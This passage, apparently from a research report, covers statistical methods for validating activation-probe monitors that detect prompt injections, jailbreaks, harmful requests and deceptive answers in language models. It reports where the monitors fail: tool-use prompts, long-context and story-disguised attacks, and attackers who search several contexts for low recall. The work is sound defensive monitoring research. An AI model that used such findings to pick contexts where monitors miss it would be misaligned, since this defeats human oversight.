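To measure a finished probe, a developer freezes it and runs it on contexts that played no part in building it. Building includes every choice that affects the scores or the alarms, such as the layer, the way of combining tokens and the threshold. These choices can greatly change the results. Across the five layers Fomin compared on Llama, overall held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%, and accuracy on BIPIA ranged from 7.4% to 63.1%. For the other three models, Fomin picked the layer with the best held-out accuracy, so those held-out results are slightly optimistic and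 the true gaps are probably a little larger than reported.

A developer with few contexts can avoid this bias by nesting one test inside another. For each of the 17 datasets, the developer leaves it out, runs a leave-one-dataset-out test on the other 16 to choose the layer and threshold, and then scores the monitor on the dataset left out. This takes 17 × 16 = 272 extra training runs for each design considered, which is practical for simple probes because logistic regressions train in minutes.

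In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the finished probes. The training, validation and test data shared no prompts, and the team set each probe's threshold on validation data that differed in kind from the test data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to coding in the validation set. Four kinds of test data, including attacks buried in very long prompts, appeared in neither training nor validation.

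At one fixed threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts, 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. A basic linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in very long prompts, a failure that tests on short prompts could not have revealed. The selected probe was chosen by comparing test errors, so its test results may be somewhat too favorable.

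McKenzie and colleagues used only the synthetic training data to choose which layer to probe. They used parts of four of their six outside datasets to compare designs, but kept the other two out of all development. On one of these two, Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every language-model monitor except the largest. On the other, a mental-health dataset, the probes did worse than almost all of those monitors, and the researchers do not know why. Two contexts are too few to show which result is typical.

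### Metrics that depend on a threshold

A deployed monitor needs a threshold, and the best one can differ greatly between contexts. In Fomin's tests, the threshold that best balanced precision and recall ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so no single threshold would be close to the best for all three.

AUROC gives little weight to the low false-positive rates at which most monitors have to run. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, from 0 to 100%. The part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that area. A monitor could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch nothing until its false-positive rate exceeded 1%.

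Real probes can show a milder version of this. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts, changing about three characters in each, and then tested a probe trained on clean text. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

The two metrics can move in opposite directions. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) studied a technique in which the developer appends a short instruction to the user's message and reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction. One version asked the model to label the message "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average AUROC on left-out datasets by 3.6 points but lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 8.4 points. On HarmBench, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.90 while recall dropped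 from 24% to 4.5%. An instruction that named the real categories, malicious and benign, improved both averages.

The best of McKenzie and colleagues' probes had 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. By this measure, the probes did badly on every outside dataset except one, a set of medical transcripts. Some of these figures are imprecise because some of the datasets are too small for measuring a 1% rate. The smallest has only 43 harmless conversations, so one false alarm gives a rate of 2.3%.

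An error in setting the threshold can change a headline result without affecting AUROC. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe for deception caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that figure only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The probe's score for an answer is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the level that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the level that 1% of tokens exceeded.

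When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole answers, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The scores were the same, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original had probably flagged more than 1% of harmless answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves noted that results were very sensitive to the choice of threshold.

"Recall at a 1% false-positive rate" can also refer to two procedures. The developer may set the threshold once, on separate harmless cases, or reset it in every test context so that exactly 1% of the harmless cases there raise an alarm. David and colleagues reset it in their leave-one-dataset-out tests, and recall for their linear probe still ranged from 0.5% on a dataset of attacks on AI agents to 93.5% on SafeGuard. Resetting the threshold is realistic only if the operator will have access to labelled harmless cases from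 the new context before relying on the monitor. Otherwise the developer should fix the threshold in advance and report both recall and the false-positive rate, as Kramár and colleagues did.

### Averages and pooled scores

David and Fomin also tested an instruction that only asked the model to read the message carefully. Its average effect on Llama was close to zero, a loss of 0.4 AUROC points over nine datasets. But AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on Deepset and from 0.81 to 0.88 on HarmBench, and fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap, the password-extraction dataset. Without Mosscap, the average would have been a gain of 1.9 points. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the instruction would badly weaken a monitor meant to protect passwords.

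Pooling the scores before calculating AUROC causes a different problem, because it compares prompts from different datasets. Suppose that in one dataset the harmless prompts score 0.1 and the malicious ones 0.3, and in another the harmless prompts score 0.6 and the malicious ones 0.8. AUROC is 1 in each dataset. If both are the same size, pooling them creates a set in which a quarter of the pairs have a malicious prompt at 0.3 and a harmless one at 0.6, so AUROC drops to 0.75.

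Leave-one-dataset-out testing makes such offsets likely, because each dataset's scores come from a different probe. David and colleagues repeated the method with 29 datasets and five types of probe. For one small neural network, the separate AUROCs averaged 0.844 and the pooled AUROC was 0.747.

Pooling can also make a monitor look better than it is. A probe may easily tell malicious prompts in one dataset from harmless prompts in another, even if it can't separate the two within either dataset. Fomin's main result, an AUROC of 0.912, is pooled. Within the six mixed datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

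Researchers often have to pool datasets because AUROC compares malicious cases with harmless ones, so it can't be computed for a dataset that contains only one class. Of David and colleagues' 29 datasets, 22 contain only one class. David and Fomin get around this by comparing the malicious prompts in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. This gives an AUROC for all nine datasets that contain attacks, instead of only the four that contain both classes. Because the pool is the same each time, the nine AUROCs cannot differ because of the harmless prompts. The scores still come from different probes, so David and Fomin rely on changes between instructions and not on the absolute values.

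A shared pool cannot show how many false alarms a monitor will raise in a new context, because the pool's harmless cases come from other contexts. David and Fomin's pool is mostly chat messages and general instructions. The operator of an email assistant needs to know whether the monitor can tell emails that contain injections from ordinary emails, and a comparison with chat messages does not test that.

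The false-positive rate can differ greatly between kinds of harmless text. In David and colleagues' tests, the linear probe flagged 0.2% of the prompts in Dolly, 93% in xLAM and 99.6% in APIGen-MT. The last two contain only harmless requests that involve software tools. A probe that used a weighted average over all tokens flagged 0.5% of xLAM but 97% of APIGen-MT.

Computing recall requires only positive examples, and computing the false-positive rate requires only negative ones, so a developer can report at least one of them for every context, at the threshold the monitor will use. Where a dataset has both classes, the developer can also report AUROC.

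## Estimating the spread and predicting the result in a new context

After measuring recall or false-positive rate in each tested context, a developer can estimate how much true performance varies between contexts and what range to expect in an untested one. The methods come from meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from separate studies. Here each context is treated as a study, with a score and its standard error.

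The recalls from Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests on the six datasets that contain only malicious prompts are a small example. Each recall comes from a different probe, so the calculations apply to the training procedure, not to one finished probe.

### Why the calculation uses log-odds

The six recalls average 73.2%, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points. A 95% prediction interval computed directly from those two figures would run from 14% to 132%, which is impossible because recall cannot exceed 100%.

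The usual solution is to convert each recall p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit:

y = ln(p / (1 − p))

A recall of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. If the test set has n bad cases, the standard error of y is approximately

s = 1 / √(n p (1 − p))

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)) converts a result y on the logit scale back to a recall p. An AUROC of A can also be converted to the logit scale, but its standard error then has to be divided by A(1 − A).

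| Dataset | Recall | Bad cases | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 520 | 2.29 | 0.15 |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 400 | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| InjecAgent | 98.9% | 1,054 | 4.50 | 0.30 |
| LLMail | 71.4% | 9,998 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Mosscap (with Gandalf) | 79.4% | 10,114 | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| Yanismiraoui | 55.8% | 1,034 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The mean log-odds is 1.50, which converts back to a recall of 82%, compared with an average recall of 73%. If log-odds follow a bell curve across contexts, 82% is the median, so half of all contexts have a recall above it. The plain average is still the right figure for the total share of bad cases caught when each context contributes the same number of them.

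Log-odds are infinite when a monitor catches everything or nothing, as happened when the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B missed every InjecAgent attack. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number caught and the number missed. The result then depends on the size of the test set, since catching none of 100 cases gives −5.3 and catching none of 1,054 gives −7.7. A better solution is to model the counts directly with a binomial distribution, which *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) recommends when researchers have the full counts.

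### Estimating τ

The six log-odds have a variance of 2.96, or a standard deviation of 1.72. Test-set noise accounts for part of this, and the simplest way to remove it is to subtract the average noise variance:

τ² = S² − average of s²

Here S² is the variance of the measured log-odds. Subtracting the average s², which is 0.02, leaves 2.94, so τ is 1.71. The correction is tiny because the test sets are large. With small test sets it can exceed S², in which case τ is usually set to zero. An estimate of zero does not show that the monitor does equally well everywhere, because a few noisy results can easily hide a real difference.

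The simple estimate treats a context with 20 bad cases and one with 10,000 as equally informative. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) takes their precision into account. It finds the value of τ that makes the observed deviations from the mean most probable, allowing for the fact that the mean comes from the same data. A computer starts with a guess at τ² and gives each context the weight w = 1/(τ² + s²). It then calculates the weighted mean μ̂ and updates the guess:

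τ² = Σw²[(y − μ̂)² − s²] / Σw² + 1/Σw

It repeats these steps until τ² stops changing. The first term is a weighted version of the subtraction above. The second corrects for a bias that arises because the observed results lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Without noise, the formula would reduce to the ordinary sample variance, which divides by k − 1 for k contexts.

For the six recalls, REML gives a τ of 1.69. Each context receives between 16.3% and 16.8% of the weight, because the real differences between contexts are so much larger than the noise that the precision of each estimate hardly affects its weight. *Meta-analysis of Gaussian individual patient data* prefers REML to moment estimators because it is more efficient, and *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* lists REML and the Paule–Mandel method as the currently recommended choices.

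DerSimonian–Laird, an older moment estimator that is still common, gives a much lower τ here, 0.55. It weights the squared deviations by 1/s², as if the contexts did not truly differ, so LLMail and Mosscap get 90% of the weight, and those two happen to have similar recalls. The resulting 95% prediction interval, 43% to 95%, excludes two of the six results used to calculate it. Collections of monitor datasets often vary this much in size, so the choice of estimator matters more than it would for clinical trials that are similar in size to each other.

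Six contexts are too few to estimate τ precisely, whichever estimator the developer uses. When noise is negligible and log-odds follow a bell curve, (k − 1)S²/τ² has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval for τ of 1.07 to 4.2. If the mean is exactly 1.50, 95% of contexts would have recalls between about 35% and 97% at the lower limit for τ. At the upper limit, that range would start at 0.1%.

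*Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (2026) recommends a confidence interval for τ alongside any prediction interval. τ and exp(τ) are also easier to interpret than τ². A τ² of 2.94 means little to most readers, but it corresponds to a τ of 1.71, and e^1.71 is 5.5, so moving up one standard deviation multiplies the odds of catching a bad case by 5.5. Recall is about 45% in a context one standard deviation below the centre and 96% in a context one standard deviation above it.

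### Q and I²

Meta-analyses usually report two other measures of variation, which developers can easily misread. Cochran's Q adds up the squared deviations from a precision-weighted mean, each divided by its noise variance:

Q = Σ (y − ȳ)² / s²

If all contexts had the same true recall, Q would be about k − 1. For the six recalls it is 734, against an expected 5, so chance cannot explain the differences. I² turns this into a percentage:

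I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The result is 99.3%. I² estimates the share of the variance in measured results that comes from real differences, roughly τ²/(τ² + s²), so it depends on the size of the test sets as well as on the monitor.

Suppose a monitor has a mean recall of 80%, and its true recall varies between contexts with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which few developers would care about. With 100 bad cases per context, the sampling noise in measured recall has a standard deviation of 4 points, and I² is 6%. With 10,000 cases I² is 86%, and with 100,000 it is 98%. Suppose a second monitor has the same mean recall, but its true recall has a standard deviation of ten points, and the developer has only 25 bad cases per context. Its I² is 61%, so by this measure it looks more consistent than the first monitor with 10,000 cases.

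IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) warn in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that in medicine, very large trials can produce a high I² even when the differences between them are tiny. Monitor datasets are often larger still, because scoring another prompt takes almost no compute. An I² near 100% is therefore mainly evidence that the test sets were large enough to measure the differences, and a developer needs τ to see whether those differences matter.

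### Predicting the next context

The true log-odds in a new context are μ + u, where u has a standard deviation of τ. The developer does not know μ and uses the estimate μ̂, which has a standard error of its own. The new context played no part in the estimate, so the two errors are independent and their variances add. Higgins and colleagues used this to propose the prediction interval

μ̂ ± t √(τ² + SE²)

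The term τ² is the real variance between contexts. Testing more contexts gives a better estimate of it but does not make it smaller. SE is the standard error of the mean. It is about τ/√k when noise is small, so it shrinks as contexts are added. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution to allow for τ being an estimate. A confidence interval for the mean is μ̂ ± t × SE, without the τ² term.

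For the six recalls, SE is 0.70 and t is 2.57 with five degrees of freedom. The confidence interval for the mean log-odds is −0.31 to 3.30, or a recall of 42% to 96%. The prediction interval extends 2.57 × √(2.94 + 0.49) = 4.76 on either side of the mean. For a new context, this gives log-odds of −3.26 to 6.26, or a recall of 4% to 99.8%.

More testing would narrow that interval, but not below a certain width. Even if testing thousands of contexts established that the mean was exactly 1.50 and τ exactly 1.71, a 95% interval for a new context would still run from 13% to 99%.

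The same distribution gives the chance that a new context falls below a chosen limit. A recall of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, which is 1.50/1.85, or 0.81, prediction standard deviations below the centre. The t-distribution therefore gives a 23% chance of a recall below 50%, and a 48% chance of one below 80%. IntHout and colleagues do a similar calculation for seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. The average benefit was statistically significant, but the estimated chance that the treatment would bring no benefit or cause harm in a new setting was 14.7%.

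False-positive rates also varied, from 0.4% to 17.4% across Fomin's five harmless datasets. The same method gives a central value of 3.6% and a prediction interval from 0.04% to 78%. So these tests, though large, do little to narrow the range of recall or false-positive rates to expect in a new context. Calculating the two intervals separately also leaves out any link between the rates. If scores rise for both classes in a new context, both rates rise together, and datasets with a single class can't be used to measure how often that happens.

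Even medical researchers have struggled to distinguish the average effect from the effect in the next case. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) examined 44 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. All 44 used a model in which effects vary between studies, but none correctly interpreted the summary result as an average. IntHout and colleagues later calculated prediction intervals for 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had statistically significant averages and some measured variation. In 72% of them, the interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

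### The choice of multiplier

Statisticians disagree about how many degrees of freedom the t-distribution should have. Higgins and colleagues chose k − 2 and called it a compromise between earlier proposals, which ranged from k − 4 to k − 1. Using k − 2 allows an interval with as few as three studies and is a little more cautious than k − 1, which IntHout and colleagues used. In *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, Jackson and White (2018) call the k − 2 version an "ad hoc modification". In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024) write that it has "no convincing theoretical basis".

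Their survey of software shows why a developer needs to check the settings. The R package meta uses k − 2 by default, while metafor, another R package, uses the normal distribution, which makes no allowance for uncertainty in τ. The commercial program Comprehensive Meta-Analysis offers only the DerSimonian–Laird estimate with k − 2. With the six recalls, these choices give quite different intervals:

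| Estimate of τ | Multiplier | 95% prediction interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple moment (1.71) | 2.57 (t, k − 1) | 4% to 99.8% |
| Simple moment (1.71) | 2.78 (t, k − 2) | 3% to 99.9% |
| Simple moment (1.71) | 1.96 (normal) | 11% to 99.4% |
| DerSimonian–Laird (0.55) | 2.78 (t, k − 2) | 43% to 95% |

For monitors with large test sets, there is a good argument for k − 1. If noise is negligible, the developer effectively observes the true log-odds in each context. The t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom is then exactly right for predicting one more value, as long as the log-odds follow a bell curve. The dispute mainly concerns small, noisy studies. It also matters less as contexts are added. With three contexts, the multiplier is 4.3 for k − 1 and 12.7 for k − 2, but with ten contexts the two are 2.26 and 2.31.

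The bell curve is a bigger assumption. InjecAgent, the best result, lies far above the other five. Without it, the standard deviation drops from 1.72 to 1.00 and the lower end of the prediction interval rises from 4% to 11%. Including this excellent result therefore lowers the prediction for bad contexts, because a symmetrical curve wide enough to include InjecAgent must extend equally far down. Six points are too few to show whether the true distribution has that shape, so a developer should report the interval with and without any result that has this much influence.

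### What simulations find with few contexts

A 95% prediction interval should contain the true result of a new context 95% of the time. The percentage of the time it actually does is called its coverage, which statisticians test by simulating many sets of studies from a known distribution. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, simulated sets of 4 to 20 studies, with 5,000 sets for each combination of settings. The standard intervals, including the versions with k − 1 and k − 2 degrees of freedom, often had coverage well below 95%, especially with five studies and small or moderate real differences between them.

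The formula uses only a single estimate of τ, which is a problem. Noma and Schwarzer instead work out which values of τ² are compatible with the observed Q and draw one at random. They then draw a mean that is plausible given that τ², and a new true effect from the resulting bell curve. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the simulated effects as the interval. Its coverage was as good as or better than existing methods' coverage, but the interval was sometimes slightly too wide when real differences were small. For six trials of intravenous iron in heart failure, the method gave a risk ratio between 0.49 and 1.20 in a new setting, compared with 0.58 to 1.14 from the formula with k − 2.

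Kronthaler and Held (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a related method in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*. Their intervals typically had the right coverage with more than three studies, while versions that ignored the uncertainty in τ typically did not.

Correct coverage with so few studies can be misleading, because it is an average over all the sets of studies that researchers might have collected. Matrai and colleagues simulated sets of 3 to 100 studies in 3,024 scenarios and looked at individual intervals. With five studies, one of the methods had an average coverage close to 95% because many intervals that were too wide offset a few that were far too narrow. Between 60 and 70% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a small number covered only 20 to 60%.

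With six contexts and negligible noise, for example, there is a 6% chance that S, the standard deviation of the six results, is less than half the true τ. The prediction interval then covers at most 83% of contexts, even if the estimated mean is exactly right. There is about a 40% chance that S is larger than τ, in which case a well-centred interval covers more than 99%. The developer has only one set of contexts and can't tell which has happened. To address this, the developer can calculate a tolerance bound, which is a level that a given share of contexts will exceed with a stated confidence.

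Researchers draw different conclusions from such simulations about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Matrai and colleagues advise against reporting one with fewer than ten studies unless the researcher understands and states that the coverage is an average. They note that the *Cochrane Handbook* also sets the minimum at ten. They also report that Partlett and Riley (2017), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, found that the standard interval performs well with as few as five studies if the studies are of similar size and I² is above 30%.

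Monitor tests with large datasets easily meet the condition on I², so their average coverage should be better than in most of these medical simulations. Individual intervals are still unreliable, however, when there are few contexts. With six contexts, a prediction interval is still better than an average alone because it shows how little the tests establish, but its lower limit is not a guaranteed minimum.

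Matrai and colleagues also use their results to reinterpret the figure from IntHout and colleagues. The meta-analyses in that collection had a median of four studies, so many of the prediction intervals that included the possibility of no effect may have been too wide. Similarly, the lower limit of 4% in the interval for the six recalls is compatible with the data, but it isn't evidence that contexts with 4% recall exist.

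### Bayesian models, resampling and conformal methods

A Bayesian hierarchical model uses the same two levels but adds prior distributions for μ and τ. It combines these priors with the data to get a range of plausible values for μ and τ, then simulates new contexts from those values. The prediction therefore includes the uncertainty in τ without requiring a choice of degrees of freedom. The model can also use counts of caught and missed cases directly, and include extra levels for families of related datasets.

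A Bayesian prediction interval is sensitive to the prior when there are few contexts. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. With a uniform prior for τ, the 95% prediction interval for the difference from healthy people was −0.12 to 0.84. With another common prior, chosen because it is meant to add little information, it was −0.008 to 0.73. The classical formula gave −0.01 to 0.74. The prior would matter more with six contexts, so a developer should show the result under several priors. It would be sensible to base one of them on the values of τ for earlier monitors of the same kind.

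A hierarchical model can also be used to update the prediction with a few labelled cases from the new context. Suppose an operator obtains ten bad cases there and the monitor catches five. The observed log-odds of catching a bad case are 0, with a noise variance of 0.4. Combining this result with the earlier prediction (centre 1.50, variance 3.43) gives an estimated recall of 54% and narrows the 95% range from 4%–99.8% to about 27%–79%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the ten new cases, because the other contexts vary too much to add much information.

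Resampling can estimate the spread without assuming that results follow a bell curve. In the bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. To reflect variation between contexts, it must draw whole contexts, and then perhaps cases within each. Drawing only cases keeps the same contexts every time, so it measures only test-set noise, which can be much smaller than the variation between contexts. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four language models on questions in several languages. The standard deviation of a model's score was 5 to 12 points between languages, but averaged between 0.7 and 1.5 points within a language, where the variation came from resampling questions and repeating runs.

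Resampling contexts is useful for statistics that have no simple standard error, such as the median recall or the difference between two monitors' rankings. It works poorly with very few contexts. For the six recalls, it would give the mean log-odds a standard error of 0.64 instead of 0.70, and the simplest bootstrap interval omits the larger multiplier that small samples need. It is also bad for predicting recall in a new context, because no resampled context can have a recall below HarmBench's 42.8%.

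Conformal methods predict from ranks, so the prediction does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If seven contexts are exchangeable and no two results are equal, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the seventh has a 1/7 chance, or 14%, of scoring below all of the first six. The bell-curve model gives a similar chance, 19%, of a recall below 42.8%. The chance that the new result falls between the lowest and highest of the six is 5/7, or 71%.

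A developer can't establish more than that from the ranks of six contexts. Raising the figure to 95% would take 39 contexts. A lower limit alone would take 19, because the chance that a new context falls below the worst of 19 others is 1 in 20. The argument applies to measured recall in a new context whose test set is like the others, so a small test set there would add noise.

Such a calculation has to use the context as its unit. Standard conformal software ranks individual cases, which is valid when a new case comes from the same source as the others. The six datasets contain 23,120 malicious prompts, most of them from LLMail and Mosscap. Pooling these prompts would give a very narrow prediction for further prompts from the same six datasets, but it would not hold for a seventh, because prompts in one dataset resemble each other more than they resemble prompts from elsewhere.

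### How other fields report performance in new settings

Medical researchers face almost the same problem with clinical prediction models, formulas that estimate a patient's risk from measurements such as age and blood pressure. They fit a model at some hospitals, then test it unchanged at others, where patients and record-keeping differ. They often measure discrimination with the C-statistic, which is the same as AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome.

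Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, combine such results with the formula from Higgins and colleagues. The resulting interval gives an approximate range for the model's performance in a new but similar setting. They stress that the interval assumes true performance follows a normal distribution across settings. In their simulations, the C-statistic was often skewed, and converting it to log-odds brought its distribution much closer to normal, so the conversion is also a sensible default for a monitor's AUROC.

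They treat calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and what happens to patients, as a separate result with its own spread. A model can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still overestimate everyone's risk at one of them. A monitor's scores can shift in the same way, so a developer should calculate separate intervals for AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate.

Tests of language models have begun to include prediction intervals too. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that label a text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. It scored each system on ten social-media datasets in five languages, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives all four emotions equal weight. It mainly compared Jev, a commercial system used without any training on the datasets, with a smaller model trained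 separately on each one.

On average the two were almost equal, with Jev 0.009 behind, but on individual datasets Jev ranged from 0.133 ahead to 0.181 behind. Piccolo and colleagues estimated τ by REML at 0.085, with an average difference of −0.011. Using k − 2 degrees of freedom, they calculated a prediction interval of −0.22 to 0.20 and concluded that either approach could win by a wide margin on a new dataset. I² was 0.97, which is high, as expected with large test sets.

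Their paper also shows how easily a claim about the average can be mistaken for one about the next dataset. They call a result "generalisable to new datasets" if the average difference is statistically significant in a statistical model that allows for variation between datasets. Jev's mean advantage of 0.155 over models trained on a different dataset meets this standard, but the prediction interval of −0.01 to 0.32 narrowly includes a small disadvantage on a new dataset. Against another such model, the advantage of 0.083 was significant on the datasets tested but not in the statistical model that allows for variation, and the prediction interval was −0.13 to 0.29. A validation claim for a monitor should specify whether it rests on the datasets tested, the average across datasets, or the prediction interval for a new dataset.

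### When contexts are not exchangeable

None of these methods can show whether the new context belongs with the ones tested. Higgins and colleagues point out that exchangeability is a judgement and does not require the studies to be a random sample. A developer can therefore assume it for a set of existing benchmarks, but not for a new context that they already know differs in a way that matters.

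In that case the interval may be centred on the wrong value, too narrow or both. Fomin's five harmless datasets contain chat messages, instructions and emails, and the prediction interval calculated from their false-positive rates had an upper limit of 78%. But David and colleagues' similar linear probe flagged more than 90% of the harmless requests in each of two datasets that involve software tools. An operator of an AI agent would have known that the agent's requests involve tools and that none of Fomin's datasets was built around tool use. The interval did not cover the higher rates because the calculation did not account for that difference.

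If contexts differ in a known way, a developer can include that difference in the model. For example, a regression across contexts might predict log-odds from the type of attack or the language. τ then measures only the variation those factors don't explain, and the contexts need to be exchangeable only after allowing for them. Such a regression needs more data than most collections of monitor tests have. Only two of the six malicious datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, cover direct harmful requests, and their recalls differ so much that the average for that type would be highly uncertain.

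A prediction interval can be too narrow for a reason that is harder to notice, which is that the tested contexts share an origin. Suppose all six tested contexts come from one source and their true log-odds have a correlation of 0.5, while the new context comes from another source. The shared part moves all six results together, so it does not appear in the spread between them. The observed variance then estimates only half of τ², and the shared part adds to the error in the mean. As a result, a nominal 95% prediction interval would contain the new result only 82% of the time. Fomin similarly warns that leaving out one dataset at a time understates the drop in performance in deployment when the datasets share a methodology.

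The 23% chance of a recall below 50% also assumes that nobody chooses the new context because of how the monitor performs there. An attacker who can try several contexts and keep the one that works best is much more likely to find one with recall that low. If we treat 23% as the known share of such contexts, an attacker who makes five independent tries has a 1 − 0.77⁵, or 73%, chance of finding at least one.

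## How many contexts are needed to bound failure

Unless the contexts are few enough to list and test in full, a developer cannot determine how badly a monitor does in its worst context, however many they test. Suppose a monitor misses every bad case in one context out of 10,000. A developer who samples 59 contexts at random has a 99.4% chance of not drawing that one, and would then get the same results as if that context did not exist.

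A developer can, however, bound how common bad contexts are by choosing a floor, such as a recall of 50%, and working out the largest share of contexts in which the monitor could plausibly fall below it.

### Counting the contexts below a floor

Let p be the share of contexts in which true recall is below the floor. A random context is above the floor with probability 1 − p, so k independent ones are all above it with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, 59 contexts will all be above the floor only 4.8% of the time. A developer who tests 59 and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 5%. For other values of p, the number of contexts must satisfy

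(1 − p)^k ≤ 0.05

which works out at roughly 3/p contexts.

If the monitor fails in some contexts, the developer adds up the binomial probabilities of that many failures or fewer, and the total must again be at most 5%. The table gives the smallest number of contexts that meets this limit.

| Share of bad contexts to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
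| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, gives the figures in the last two rows and notes that the industry commonly uses 59 runs.

The developer has to choose the number of contexts and the number of failures allowed before testing. Suppose a developer plans to test 59 contexts, finds one failure, tests 34 more contexts without another failure and reports the result for all 93. If the monitor fails in 5% of contexts, it will pass this procedure 7.5% of the time, so the real confidence is 92.5%.

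The rule also gives the bound for a given number of contexts. If none of ten contexts fails, up to 26% of contexts could still be bad. If none of twenty fails, up to 14% could be. With a floor of 50% recall, one of Fomin's six malicious datasets fails (HarmBench, at 42.8%), so up to 58% of contexts could be bad.

These numbers are for a very large population of contexts. A company with exactly 100 customers, each with its own system prompt, needs to test fewer. If five or more of the 100 contexts were bad, a random 45 would include at least one of them with 95% probability, so 45 clean results are enough to rule that out at 95% confidence.

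The right p to aim for depends on how many new contexts the monitor will be used in. If 5% of contexts are bad, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 new contexts will be bad. A bound of 5% may be good enough for a single deployment, but it is weak for a monitor that a laboratory plans to run across thousands of customers.

These bounds assume that the contexts are independent random draws from the population the claim is about, so a set of related contexts counts only as its effective number of independent contexts. The bounds do not cover contexts an adversary chooses, because those are not a random sample.

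### Good monitors can fail the test

A test that allows no failures is hard even for a good monitor to pass. If 1% of contexts are bad, a monitor passes a test of 59 random contexts only 55% of the time. If 2% are bad, it passes 30% of the time. Both monitors meet the 5% standard, but a developer using this test would often reject them.

Allowing a few failures reduces this problem but requires more contexts. With 153 contexts and up to three failures allowed, passing the test still gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of contexts are bad. A monitor with 1% bad contexts passes 93% of the time, and one with 2% passes 63%. Hallee recommends using 153 runs for simulations of a test reactor in Idaho because the results are more accurate and repeatable than those from 59 runs.

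The calculation also assumes the developer knows whether each context is above or below the floor, but the developer sees only measured recall. Suppose the floor is 50% and true recall in some context is 40%. With 20 bad cases, measured recall will still be 50% or higher 24% of the time. With 100 bad cases, that happens about 3% of the time. The opposite error also occurs: if true recall is 55%, measured recall can easily be 45% on a small test set. A cautious developer would count a context as clean only if the lower confidence limit for its recall is above the floor.

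### The worst result as a floor

A developer with no particular minimum recall in mind can use the lowest recall among the tested contexts. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out the theory in 1941. More than 5% of contexts can have a lower recall than the worst one tested only if none of the k tested contexts came from the worst 5%, which has probability 0.95^k. With 59 contexts, that probability is just under 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of contexts have a lower recall than the worst one tested.

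*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) applies this to 21 measurements of radioactivity in a large collection of waste objects. The highest reading was 157 becquerels per square centimetre. With 95% confidence, at most 13.3% of the objects exceed it. The same calculation for the six recalls gives a looser bound, that at most 39% of contexts have a recall below HarmBench's 42.8%.

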